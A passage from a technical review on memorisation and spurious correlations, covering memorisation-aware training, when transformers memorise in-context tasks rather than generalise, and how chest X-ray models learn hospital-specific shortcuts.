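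Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate the missing ingredient. Their inputs have three parts:

x = (x_y, γx_a, ε).

Here x_y is an invariant feature centred on the label y, and x_a is an environmental feature centred on an attribute a, such as the background. The vector ε is random noise that differs between examples. The factor γ (no longer a margin) makes the environmental feature larger and so faster to learn. The attribute a equals y with probability ρ in training, for example 0.9, and with probability 0.5 in the test data.

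Without the noise, a linear model trained by ERM learns the background first, gets the exceptions wrong, and then shifts to the invariant feature to correct them. With noise, it can fit the exceptions through ε, so the correction never comes. Bayat and colleagues prove that, as the data grow and the regularisation vanishes at a suitable rate, the model without noise predicts y on new inputs and the model with noise predicts a. The second model is therefore right only half of the time. (To memorise all the exceptions, a linear model needs a number of noise features comparable to the number of exceptions, which is more than the theorem's stated conditions guarantee.)

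Their remedy, *memorisation-aware training* (MAT), uses the fact that a network cannot have memorised an image it never saw. Two networks each train on a random half of the data and make predictions for the other half. MAT turns these into calibrated probabilities p(y | x) and trains a new model with the loss

cross-entropy( softmax( f(x) + log p(· | x) ), y ).

Suppose the held-out prediction for an image is "landbird", and such predictions are right 95% of the time. The shift then favours "landbird" by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If the bird is a landbird, the loss is already low and f has little to learn from the image. If it is a waterbird on land, f has to outweigh this shift using evidence that the first networks missed.

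The table shows the results when the experimenters had group labels for the validation data but not for the training data.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, MAT | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
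| CivilComments (text) | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

The average fell on three of the four datasets. Some loss is expected because the background is useful when the familiar pattern holds. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this kind of trade-off for regression.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the shift itself. Without group labels, MAT reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.9% on CelebA. An earlier method, which uses the same kind of held-out predictions to infer groups and then trains for the worst-performing group, reached 88.1% and 89.1%. On CivilComments, the earlier method reached 72.2% and MAT 68.1%. The held-out predictions may therefore matter more than how the learner uses them.

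Bayat and colleagues also measured sample memorisation by estimating how much each training image affects the model's prediction for that same image. The rare groups in Waterbirds had higher memorisation scores than the common ones under ERM, while MAT made the scores lower overall and similar across groups.

They argue that shifting the scores is safer than reweighting examples because it changes the classifier at which training ends. In their demonstration, with 100 points in two dimensions, reweighting still led to the largest-margin classifier, while shifting did not. But the shift in that demonstration grew in proportion to the model's weights, whereas MAT's stays fixed. If a model trained for long enough on separable data, its scores could grow until a fixed shift had little effect. In the experiments, MAT also relied on early stopping.

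### How far the theorem reaches

Wald and colleagues prove that for each margin there is a problem in which interpolation fails, but not that it fails in every problem. Their theorem also restricts θ₂. With two equally large environments, θ₂ must be above about −0.01 even at the largest margin allowed, so the theorem does not cover a second environment in which the spurious direction clearly reverses. It covers every θ₂ only if the first environment has more than 4,600 times as many examples as the second. The robust error is the error on the worst target, so the same classifier may still be accurate at θ = 0.

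The theorem covers only linear classifiers. A more flexible model can fit every training example by matching an invariant predictor everywhere except at the few training examples that predictor gets wrong, and treating those as special cases. Bayat and colleagues observed something similar in a small regression task with noisy labels. When the example-specific features were weak, the model followed the true curve and fitted the noise with sharp spikes at the training points. When those features were ten times stronger, it learned the curve only partially. For linear models, *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) proves that overfitting can stay benign when only the distribution of inputs changes. Roughly, the target inputs must not vary more than the training inputs in the many minor directions that absorb the noise.

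A model can also rely on the background without fitting every training example exactly. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds that correctly classified only 47.83% of the landbirds on water in the training set and 35.68% of those in the test set. For landbirds on land, both figures were about 97%. The 12-point gap between training and test accuracy in the rare group suggests some memorisation, but most of the failure was already present in training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove for a simplified network that a spurious feature dominates early training if it is strong and common enough. At that stage, the examples that contradict the feature have a higher loss than a 50–50 guess would give. The model relies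 on the spurious feature before it memorises these exceptions, and memorising them can then prevent it from correcting that reliance.

### Pretrained models

The evidence from pretrained models is more favourable to interpolation. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that, under plain ERM, larger pretrained models had better worst-group accuracy than smaller ones, while larger models trained from scratch did no worse. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose large models did worse when the rare groups had extra weight.

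LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained image and text models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, without early stopping. With a suitable method of balancing the classes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept rising with model size well beyond the size at which models began to fit every training example, by as much as 12 points among the models that did so. On CivilComments, accuracy fell slightly beyond that size. Without suitable balancing, larger models did no better or did worse.

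The same experiments also show that memorisation can do harm. When LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by showing examples from the smaller class more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed over long training runs. They attribute this to overfitting on a few rare examples that the model saw repeatedly. Discarding examples from the larger class instead avoided the collapse on these two datasets, but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it removed most of the already scarce images of landbirds on water.

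Pretraining may help because it supplies the invariant features in advance, so fine-tuning only has to give them enough weight. One popular method trains a network normally and then retrains just its last layer on held-out data, much like the second stage of Wald and colleagues' algorithm. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds that this method works mainly because the held-out data have a better balance of groups, and less because the network has not memorised the held-out examples.

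These models are tiny by current standards, and the evidence from large language models is indirect. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that keep a stable test accuracy but assign much lower probability to held-out text. They also perform worse on data from other distributions, and the problem occurs at every model size tested. This fits the idea that memorisation can do harm that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal, but it does not show that the models relied on environment-specific features.

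## When does a transformer memorise its training tasks rather than learn to solve new ones?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, tends to memorise its training tasks when there are few of them and it trains for a long time. With more tasks, it often learns a general method first and memorises the tasks later, if at all.

Most of the evidence comes from small experiments on *in-context learning*, in which a trained model works out a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, a prompt might contain several film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by an unlabelled one for the model to classify. Each task is an environment with its own distribution. With simple enough tasks, unlike with most tasks involving photographs or X-rays, we can write down both the best memorising predictor and the best general one, and see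 which the trained network resembles.

The set-up is easier than domain generalisation in one respect, because the prompt includes labelled examples from the new task. A model that fails on that task has therefore not used the information in those examples.

### The memorising and generalising predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. A task is a vector β of d weights, and the label of an input x is β·x plus noise with variance σ². They drew M training tasks from a standard normal distribution before training began. Each training prompt uses one of these tasks with new inputs and noise, and the transformer learns to predict each label from the examples before it.

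The best predictor for the training tasks is a posterior average over all M of them. It weights each task by how well that task fits the prompt:

β̂ = Σᵢ pᵢβᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − βᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ).

This is the *memorising predictor*. Like the classifier w(e, ψ) described earlier, it recognises the environment and applies that environment's rule.

The best predictor for new tasks from the same normal distribution is ridge regression, which fits a line to the prompt's examples and pulls the weights slightly towards zero:

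β̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt and y lists their labels. This *generalising predictor* does not use the training tasks.

Suppose there is a single input, the noise variance is 0.25, and the two training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1. The prompt comes from a new task with slope 0.5, and its first example is x = 1, y = 0.5, with zero noise. Slope 1 misses this label by 0.5 and slope −1 misses it by 1.5, so they get weights of 0.982 and 0.018. The memoriser therefore estimates a slope of 0.964, while ridge regression estimates 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The table shows what happens when the prompt repeats the example.

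| True slope | Examples in the prompt | Memoriser's estimate | Ridge regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training task) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.800 |
| 1 (training task) | 4 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 (new task) | 1 | 0.964 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 (new task) | 4 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| 0.5 (new task) | 16 | 1.000 | 0.492 |

The memoriser is almost exactly right after one example from the training task, but more examples from the new task push its estimate closer to 1, which is the wrong answer.

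Every prompt in these experiments is new, so sample memorisation plays no part. The memoriser has the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks, so a learner that minimised this loss perfectly would always memorise the tasks, however many prompts it saw. This leaves open why a transformer would ever learn to solve new tasks.

### The task-diversity threshold

In their main experiments, Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on prompts of up to 16 examples with eight-dimensional inputs. They varied the number of training tasks between runs, and each standard run used 128 million prompts.

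With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer did as well as the memoriser on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved less like the memoriser and more like ridge regression. The effect of further training reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more prompts per task made the transformer behave more like the memoriser, while above it they made it behave more like ridge regression, even though the set of tasks was still finite.

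At the threshold, the transformer was about as good as ridge regression on new tasks, while the memoriser was still much worse, although it improves as it gets more tasks to average over. Averaging over thousands of memorised tasks therefore doesn't explain the transformer's performance. Above the threshold, the transformer departs from the Bayes-optimal answer for its own training set, and its training loss is higher than the memoriser's would be.

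Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the transformer was just a memoriser that stored its tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task in the memoriser with a range of similar tasks and chose the width of that range that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this smoothed memoriser. They also tested transformers on new tasks midway between two training tasks. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memoriser there, one trained on 1,024 did better but fell short of ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

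The threshold may not be permanent, since a network might memorise even 30,000 tasks if it trained for long enough. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a smaller, four-layer transformer, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Below the threshold, the network became more like ridge regression at first and then less like it. The number of training steps before this reversal grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks to the power 0.47. Above the threshold, the network kept getting closer to ridge regression through two million training steps, much longer than that pattern would predict. They took this as evidence of a real change in how the network learns, though they acknowledged that training was finite and the learning rate shrank towards the end.

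### Why the general method can come first

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the networks that at first behave like ridge regression and then specialise in their training tasks (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*). They attribute the change to a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. The memorising solution has the lower training loss, but it is more complex because it must store every task.

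Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into a formula. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of the memoriser are

γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC.

ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is a penalty for its extra complexity, which they estimate from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The constants γ and α depend on the network and the type of task. Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss overtakes the penalty. The crossover comes at

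N\* = ( ΔC / (γ·ΔL) )^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks increase ΔC, because there is more to store. They also reduce ΔL, because the memoriser's predictions get closer to those of ridge regression. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC would make the crossover four times as late, and halving ΔL as well would make it sixteen times as late. A sharp threshold in the number of tasks could therefore appear just because the experiment ended before the crossover.

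With three fitted constants, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' regression predictions. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it only to prompts from training tasks, so it does not directly predict behaviour on new ones. They also dispute the claim that training above the threshold only brings a network closer to the general solution. In their experiments on estimating the mix of balls in an urn, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards the memoriser. This doesn't settle the question for regression.

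*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies the same urn problem in the form of documents and derives the timing without fitting any constants. Each document has one of M topics, and a topic is a set of probabilities for the V words in the vocabulary. The memoriser infers which training topic the document has. The general predictor only counts words. After t words, it assigns probability (c + 1)/(t + V) to a word that has appeared c times.

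Memorising M topics over a vocabulary of V words means estimating about M·V probabilities. With n training words in total, the best possible learner's loss is about M·V/(2n) higher than that of a memoriser that knows the topics exactly, so n has to be much larger than M·V for this gap to be small. The general method is a simple function of the word counts with about V² parameters, however many topics there are. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, memorising takes about 16,000 parameters and the general method about 1,000.

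A one-layer transformer with this vocabulary and number of topics behaved as the theory predicts. Its loss on new topics fell at first and then rose as it specialised. In another experiment, with 64 words and only 32 topics, the transformer did worse on new topics than a uniform guess.

### Generalisation as an unfinished memoriser

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general solution is roughly the simplest part of the memorising one. The example with two slopes shows how this can happen. If s is the sum of x·y over the examples in the prompt, the memoriser's estimate of the slope works out to

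tanh(4s),

which is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Now suppose that a learner can only use a multiple of s, which is a straight line. If every input is 1 and the prompt has k examples, the multiple with the lowest training loss is s/(k + 0.25). This is exactly ridge regression, even though the learner has trained on only two slopes. The best straight line depends only on the mean and variance of the training slopes. Slopes of 1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, just like the normal distribution that the new tasks come from. A learner has to fit the curve as well to find out that there are only two slopes.

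Turnbull and Simon worked out the general case for kernel regression, which combines fixed features rather than learning its own. As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression first learns the average training task, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the individual tasks. They calculated these stages for 16 tasks and up to 10¹² prompts. Their experiments agreed with the theory but used only up to 50,000 prompts.

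They also trained transformers on sets of tasks from which they had removed the higher-order statistics, which make a finite set look different from a normal distribution. The transformers memorised these sets much later, even though the number of tasks was the same. Turnbull and Simon conclude that memorisation depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. Their conclusion is a little too strong, because a small set can match a normal distribution in only a limited number of ways. But the result does mean that the number of tasks is a crude measure of diversity.

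### Networks that cannot store individual tasks

*Linear attention* is a simplified transformer layer that is easier to analyse mathematically. In its usual reduced form, it multiplies the average of y·x over the prompt by a trained matrix, much like the straight line above, so it cannot store separate tasks. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) solves this model for very large input dimensions and finds a transition from memorising to generalising when the number of tasks is comparable to the dimension d. The transition occurs at this scale because the weight vectors of fewer than d tasks cannot span the whole space, which leaves some directions the model is never trained to handle.

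For the eight-dimensional inputs used by Raventós and colleagues, that scale is about eight tasks, but their threshold was above 16,000. The two figures measure different things. Linear attention generalises once the tasks cover every direction, and further training cannot make it memorise them, because it cannot express the memorising predictor. A full transformer, however, can go on to learn the individual tasks.

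*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to structured tasks, which vary more in some directions than in others. The ratio of tasks to dimensions still matters. The error fell steadily as training tasks were added if the new tasks varied in the same directions as the training tasks, but it could rise if the new tasks lay along directions in which the training tasks varied little. A measure of the alignment between training and new tasks also predicted the performance of full transformers.

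Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the whole course of training for one layer of linear attention with a finite number of prompts. Training proceeds independently along separate directions in parameter space, each at its own speed. When there are fewer prompts than parameters, the data leave some directions unconstrained. With ten-dimensional inputs, the model has 110 parameters. When trained on ten prompts, it fitted them almost perfectly while its loss on new tasks rose, but with 100 prompts that loss fell steadily.

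However, every prompt in the experiment has its own task, so more prompts always mean more tasks. A model that fits ten prompts perfectly may have memorised ten examples rather than ten distributions. The result explains how too little data causes overfitting in this model, but it doesn't distinguish sample memorisation from distribution memorisation.

### Two circuits and two thresholds

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside two-layer transformers to find out how they memorise and generalise. Each task is a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Every chain has ten states and its own table of probabilities.

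The general solution uses an *induction head*, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt and averages what came next. The memorising solution uses a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a *task recognition head*. It turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector and averages these vectors over the sequence. A later layer uses the average, or *task vector*, to retrieve the probabilities of a chain stored in the network's weights.

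To test this explanation, they took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network's predictions then followed the first chain.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. The first, at about 94, depends on which circuit forms first. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising gets slower as chains are added. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random starting weights, some developed an induction head early and others never did. When the researchers slowed the induction head's learning, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving a later layer the identity of the chain that produced the sequence, the threshold rose tenfold.

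Above 94 chains, the network generalised first but could still memorise later. The delay grew rapidly with the number of chains. Extrapolating a fitted curve suggests that the delay becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains, so that the network never memorises, though a second method put this threshold at about 5,000. The paper attributes this second threshold to limited capacity, because the network cannot store and retrieve that many chains. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten.

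Two thresholds could also explain the disagreement over long training. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found looks like a capacity limit, since it was lower in the smaller network. The slow drift that Wurgaft and colleagues saw is what we would expect just below such a limit.

### What changes the threshold

Larger networks usually need more training tasks before they stop memorising. Raventós and colleagues found that adding layers to their small transformer or widening its embeddings raised this threshold, though widening their larger transformer made no difference. Wurgaft and colleagues also saw more memorisation in wider networks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate.

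The threshold rises with the dimension of the inputs. In the regression experiments, it roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about 16,000 tasks for eight dimensions to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks densely grows exponentially with the dimension, so the transformers cannot have relied on dense coverage.

Context length, the number of examples in a prompt, can help or hinder learning to solve new tasks. A longer prompt gives a general method more data, and Bai and Huang found lower error on new tasks with longer prompts. It also leaves less to gain from memorising. In the example with slopes of 1 and −1, ridge regression's estimate on the training task improves from 0.8 after one example to 0.985 after 16. But Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, derive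 an error bound that gets worse with longer sequences, and their guarantee requires many more tasks than there are examples in a prompt. The bound is also worse when successive examples depend strongly on one another. In their experiments on random processes with long memory, cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this dependence was strong, but barely changed it when it was weak.

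The shape of the task distribution also affects how well a model handles new tasks. Azizian and Hasan compared training on normally distributed tasks with training on a heavy-tailed distribution, which has the same variance but includes more extreme tasks. With unlimited training tasks, the heavy-tailed distribution gave better results on new tasks far from the average and slightly worse results on typical ones. With few training tasks, the advantage disappeared, because a small sample contains too few extreme tasks.

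*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) measures diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the training tasks come from. It proves that a diverse enough set lets a simplified model solve tasks that had zero probability in training, and reports similar results for GPT-2-type transformers. A Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution could not solve those tasks, because its prior gives them zero probability.

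For non-linear tasks, the order of a network's operations also matters. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares a network that applies fixed non-linear features before attention with one that learns a non-linear function after it. Each label in the experiments is a non-linear function of one weighted sum of the inputs. The fixed-feature network could achieve lower error on the training tasks when there were few tasks and plenty of prompts. The network with the learned function typically needed fewer prompts to reach a low error. It also needed only about d examples in each prompt, whereas the fixed-feature network needed about d² to learn a quadratic component.

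### Large language models

These thresholds are hard to apply to large language models because nobody has a list of the tasks in a web-sized collection of text. Cagnetta and Christensen's rule requires the number of parameters in the process that generated the data, which is unknown for human writing. Most of the experiments also draw new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. A model that passes its threshold for linear regression has learned linear regression but may still fail on a different kind of task.

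The mechanisms may carry over to large language models better than the numbers do. Researchers had already found induction heads and internal vectors that represent the task in the prompt in these models. Gibson and colleagues reproduced both in their small networks, but no one has yet traced the circuit that produces the task vectors in a large model.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used eight sentiment and topic datasets with flipped labels to test language models during pretraining. For example, a happy review counts as negative. A model that relies on familiar associations labels the review positive, while one that learns from the prompt labels it negative. The models often switched back and forth between these behaviours as pretraining went on, unlike the small transformers, which typically generalised and then memorised.

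Size also had a different effect. On the film reviews, small models consistently stuck to the familiar associations, and large ones often followed the prompt. In the synthetic experiments, larger networks memorised more. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the flipped labels test whether a model can override an association that is right nearly everywhere else, which is a different ability from solving a new regression problem. But we can't assume a larger language model will rely more on memorised tasks just because a larger toy transformer does.

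## Do models trained on data from several hospitals learn the hospital?

Models trained on data from several hospitals almost always learn features that identify the hospital, and they often use those features to diagnose patients if disease rates differ between the training hospitals. A model that reads X-rays can identify the hospital and use the disease rate it learned for that hospital, much as a small transformer can identify a training task from its prompt.

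### How the shortcut works

Each hospital's images have recognisable features. Scanners differ in contrast and processing, and many X-rays contain text or a metal token showing which side is left. Disease rates also differ, since one hospital may X-ray mostly inpatients and another mostly outpatients. A model trained on pooled images can therefore reduce its loss by identifying where each image came from, even though the scanner has no effect on the patient's lungs.

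Medical studies usually measure accuracy by the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and the disease rate is 30% at A and 1% at B. A model ignores the lungs and outputs 0.30 for every image from A and 0.01 for every image from B. We can compare each of the 310 ill patients with each of the 1,690 healthy ones:

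| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Number of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 297,000 | Ill patient |
| A | A | 210,000 | Tie |
| B | B | 9,900 | Tie |
| B | A | 7,000 | Healthy patient |

The pooled AUC is (297,000 + 219,900/2)/523,900, or about 0.78. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. The model looks fairly good on the pooled data but cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones at either hospital.

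A trained model would normally use both the hospital and signs of disease, like the classifier w(e, ψ) that applies a separate rule in each environment. If the appearance of the lungs in an image multiplies the odds of disease by ten, the probability of disease is 81% at A and 9% at B, and both figures are correct. At a new hospital with a disease rate of 10%, the correct figure is 53%, but a model that treats the image as one from B will output 9%.

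If the model's scores for images from the new hospital are all too high or too low by the same amount, the patients stay in the same order, so the probabilities are wrong but the AUC doesn't change. The AUC falls if the error varies between patients for reasons unrelated to the disease, or if the model learned the signs of disease less well because the hospital predicted disease so well in training.

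### The pneumonia study

The best-known early evidence comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained neural networks on NIH data, Mount Sinai data or both, and used the Indiana data only for testing. The table gives AUCs on images left out of training.

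| Training data | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Ranking patients only by the disease rate at their hospital gave a pooled AUC of 0.861. This is higher than in the example above because most of the healthy patients came from NIH, where the rate was low.

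Training on both hospitals raised the pooled AUC from 0.862 to 0.931 but barely changed the AUC within either hospital, so the improvement must come from pairs of patients at different hospitals. This is better evidence that the network learned the hospital than a pooled AUC above the figures for the separate hospitals. That alone doesn't prove it, because the network trained only on Mount Sinai data, with no NIH images, also had a pooled AUC above its figures for the separate hospitals.

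The network trained on both hospitals scored much lower in Indiana than on the pooled test, so its pooled score was misleading. The study doesn't show that pooling made the network worse at a new hospital, because its Indiana AUC of 0.815 was higher than that of either single-hospital network. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so all three Indiana AUCs are uncertain.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the disease rates. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The second column below is the AUC a model would get at these rates if it used only the hospital to predict pneumonia.

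| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the pooled test when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease. Little else changed between the training sets, so this is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict the disease. Its Indiana scores were lower whenever disease rates differed between the training hospitals, which suggests that relying on the hospital hurts performance at a new one, but the uncertainty ranges for the scores of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

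A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8% respectively. A single hospital can therefore contain several environments, and training on its data alone doesn't remove the shortcut.

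### When a second hospital makes a model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test of the harm from pooling data. They treated four public collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) as four hospitals, each with at least 100,000 images. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one network on a single hospital and another on that hospital plus a second one. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals. To compute worst-group accuracy, they divided the patients into four groups, the ill and the healthy at each of the two hospitals.

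Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. This is surprising because half of the test groups came from the added hospital. With the number of training images held fixed, the figure rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of a second hospital came from having more data.

To check whether the networks were using the hospital to predict illness, Compton and colleagues looked at which patients' predictions became more accurate. A network that labels everyone from the hospital with more disease as ill, and everyone from the other as healthy, will be correct for ill patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for these two groups and fell for everyone else.

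The damage tended to be greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Predictions from a regression on the disease and the ratio of the two rates had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. Part of this has a simpler explanation. Adding mostly healthy patients makes a network less likely to diagnose the disease at any hospital, which lowers its accuracy on ill patients even if it can't tell the hospitals apart. But that would affect ill patients at both hospitals, so it doesn't easily explain the pattern in the 37 cases.

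Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts and usually hurt with pneumonia, although the rates of both conditions varied widely between hospitals. Pneumonia is harder to see, and the models' median worst-group accuracy was 16% for it, compared with 36% for enlarged hearts. Compton and colleagues suggest that identifying the hospital improves a network's predictions more when the disease is hard to recognise.

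### What balancing the data did

If both hospitals have the same disease rate, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the disease. Compton and colleagues balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate until the rates matched. This can throw away most of that hospital's data. In the example with hospitals A and B, raising B's rate to 30% would mean keeping its ten ill patients and only 23 of its 990 healthy ones.

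In the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had hurt, balancing improved on plain pooling 45 times, but only 33 of those balanced networks beat the network trained on one hospital. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy 26 times, probably because it removed useful data. Adding a second hospital and balancing did worse than using one hospital in 27% of all comparisons, and in 16% when the number of training images was the same.

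Besides losing data, balancing can leave the disease related to the hospital among images that look alike, even though it makes the two independent across the whole dataset. For example, a pale patch might come from fluid in the lungs or from one hospital's scanner. If the network can't tell which hospital took the picture, its best interpretation of the patch depends on the mix of patients in training. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the features of networks trained on that label identified the hospital with only 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for other labels.

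### Recognising the hospital is not the same as using it

A network can identify an X-ray's source from a very small part of the image. Compton and colleagues cut a square of 8×8 pixels from the centre of each X-ray, about 0.1% of the image. A network trained on these squares picked the right hospital out of four 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was 99.6% accurate at distinguishing squares from MIMIC or CheXpert from those from NIH or PadChest.

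A simple linear classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features of networks trained to diagnose disease, even networks trained on a single hospital. A network trained on one hospital could not have learned that disease is more common at some hospitals than others, so being able to identify the hospital from its features doesn't show that it uses the hospital to diagnose patients.

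The same caution applies to *pathology foundation models*, large networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue, whose features other models use for diagnosis. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of these models on images of five cancer types from five medical centres. A linear classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

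de Jong and colleagues also classified each image by its nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar features. When this gave the wrong cancer type with Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours responsible came from the same centre as the image more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The centre therefore contributed to real errors. But a nearest-neighbour classifier has to use all the features, whereas a trained classifier could learn to ignore those that encode the centre.

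A better way to test whether a model uses the hospital is to change the relation between hospital and disease and see whether the diagnoses get worse. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) did this for enlarged hearts. In training, 90% of the ill patients came from PadChest and 10% from NIH, and the test data reversed these shares. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when hospital and disease were unrelated in both training and testing. A network that relied only on the hospital would have scored 0.1, so this one must also have used the heart.

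Their second experiment used the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front, as the shortcut for pneumonia. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.20, far worse than guessing. The larger drop fits the idea that networks rely more on shortcuts when a disease is hard to see, though the two experiments also used different data.

Patient attributes can be shortcuts too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, found that networks could identify patients over 63 from an X-ray with an AUC above 0.90. When they trained a network to diagnose heart failure on data in which the condition was disproportionately common among older patients, its AUC on test data without that skew was 0.66. A network that was first trained to diagnose pneumonia on unskewed data, and then had only its last layer retrained for heart failure, reached 0.84. Age was equally detectable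 from the images in both cases, but the second network relied on it less.

### Newer pathology models

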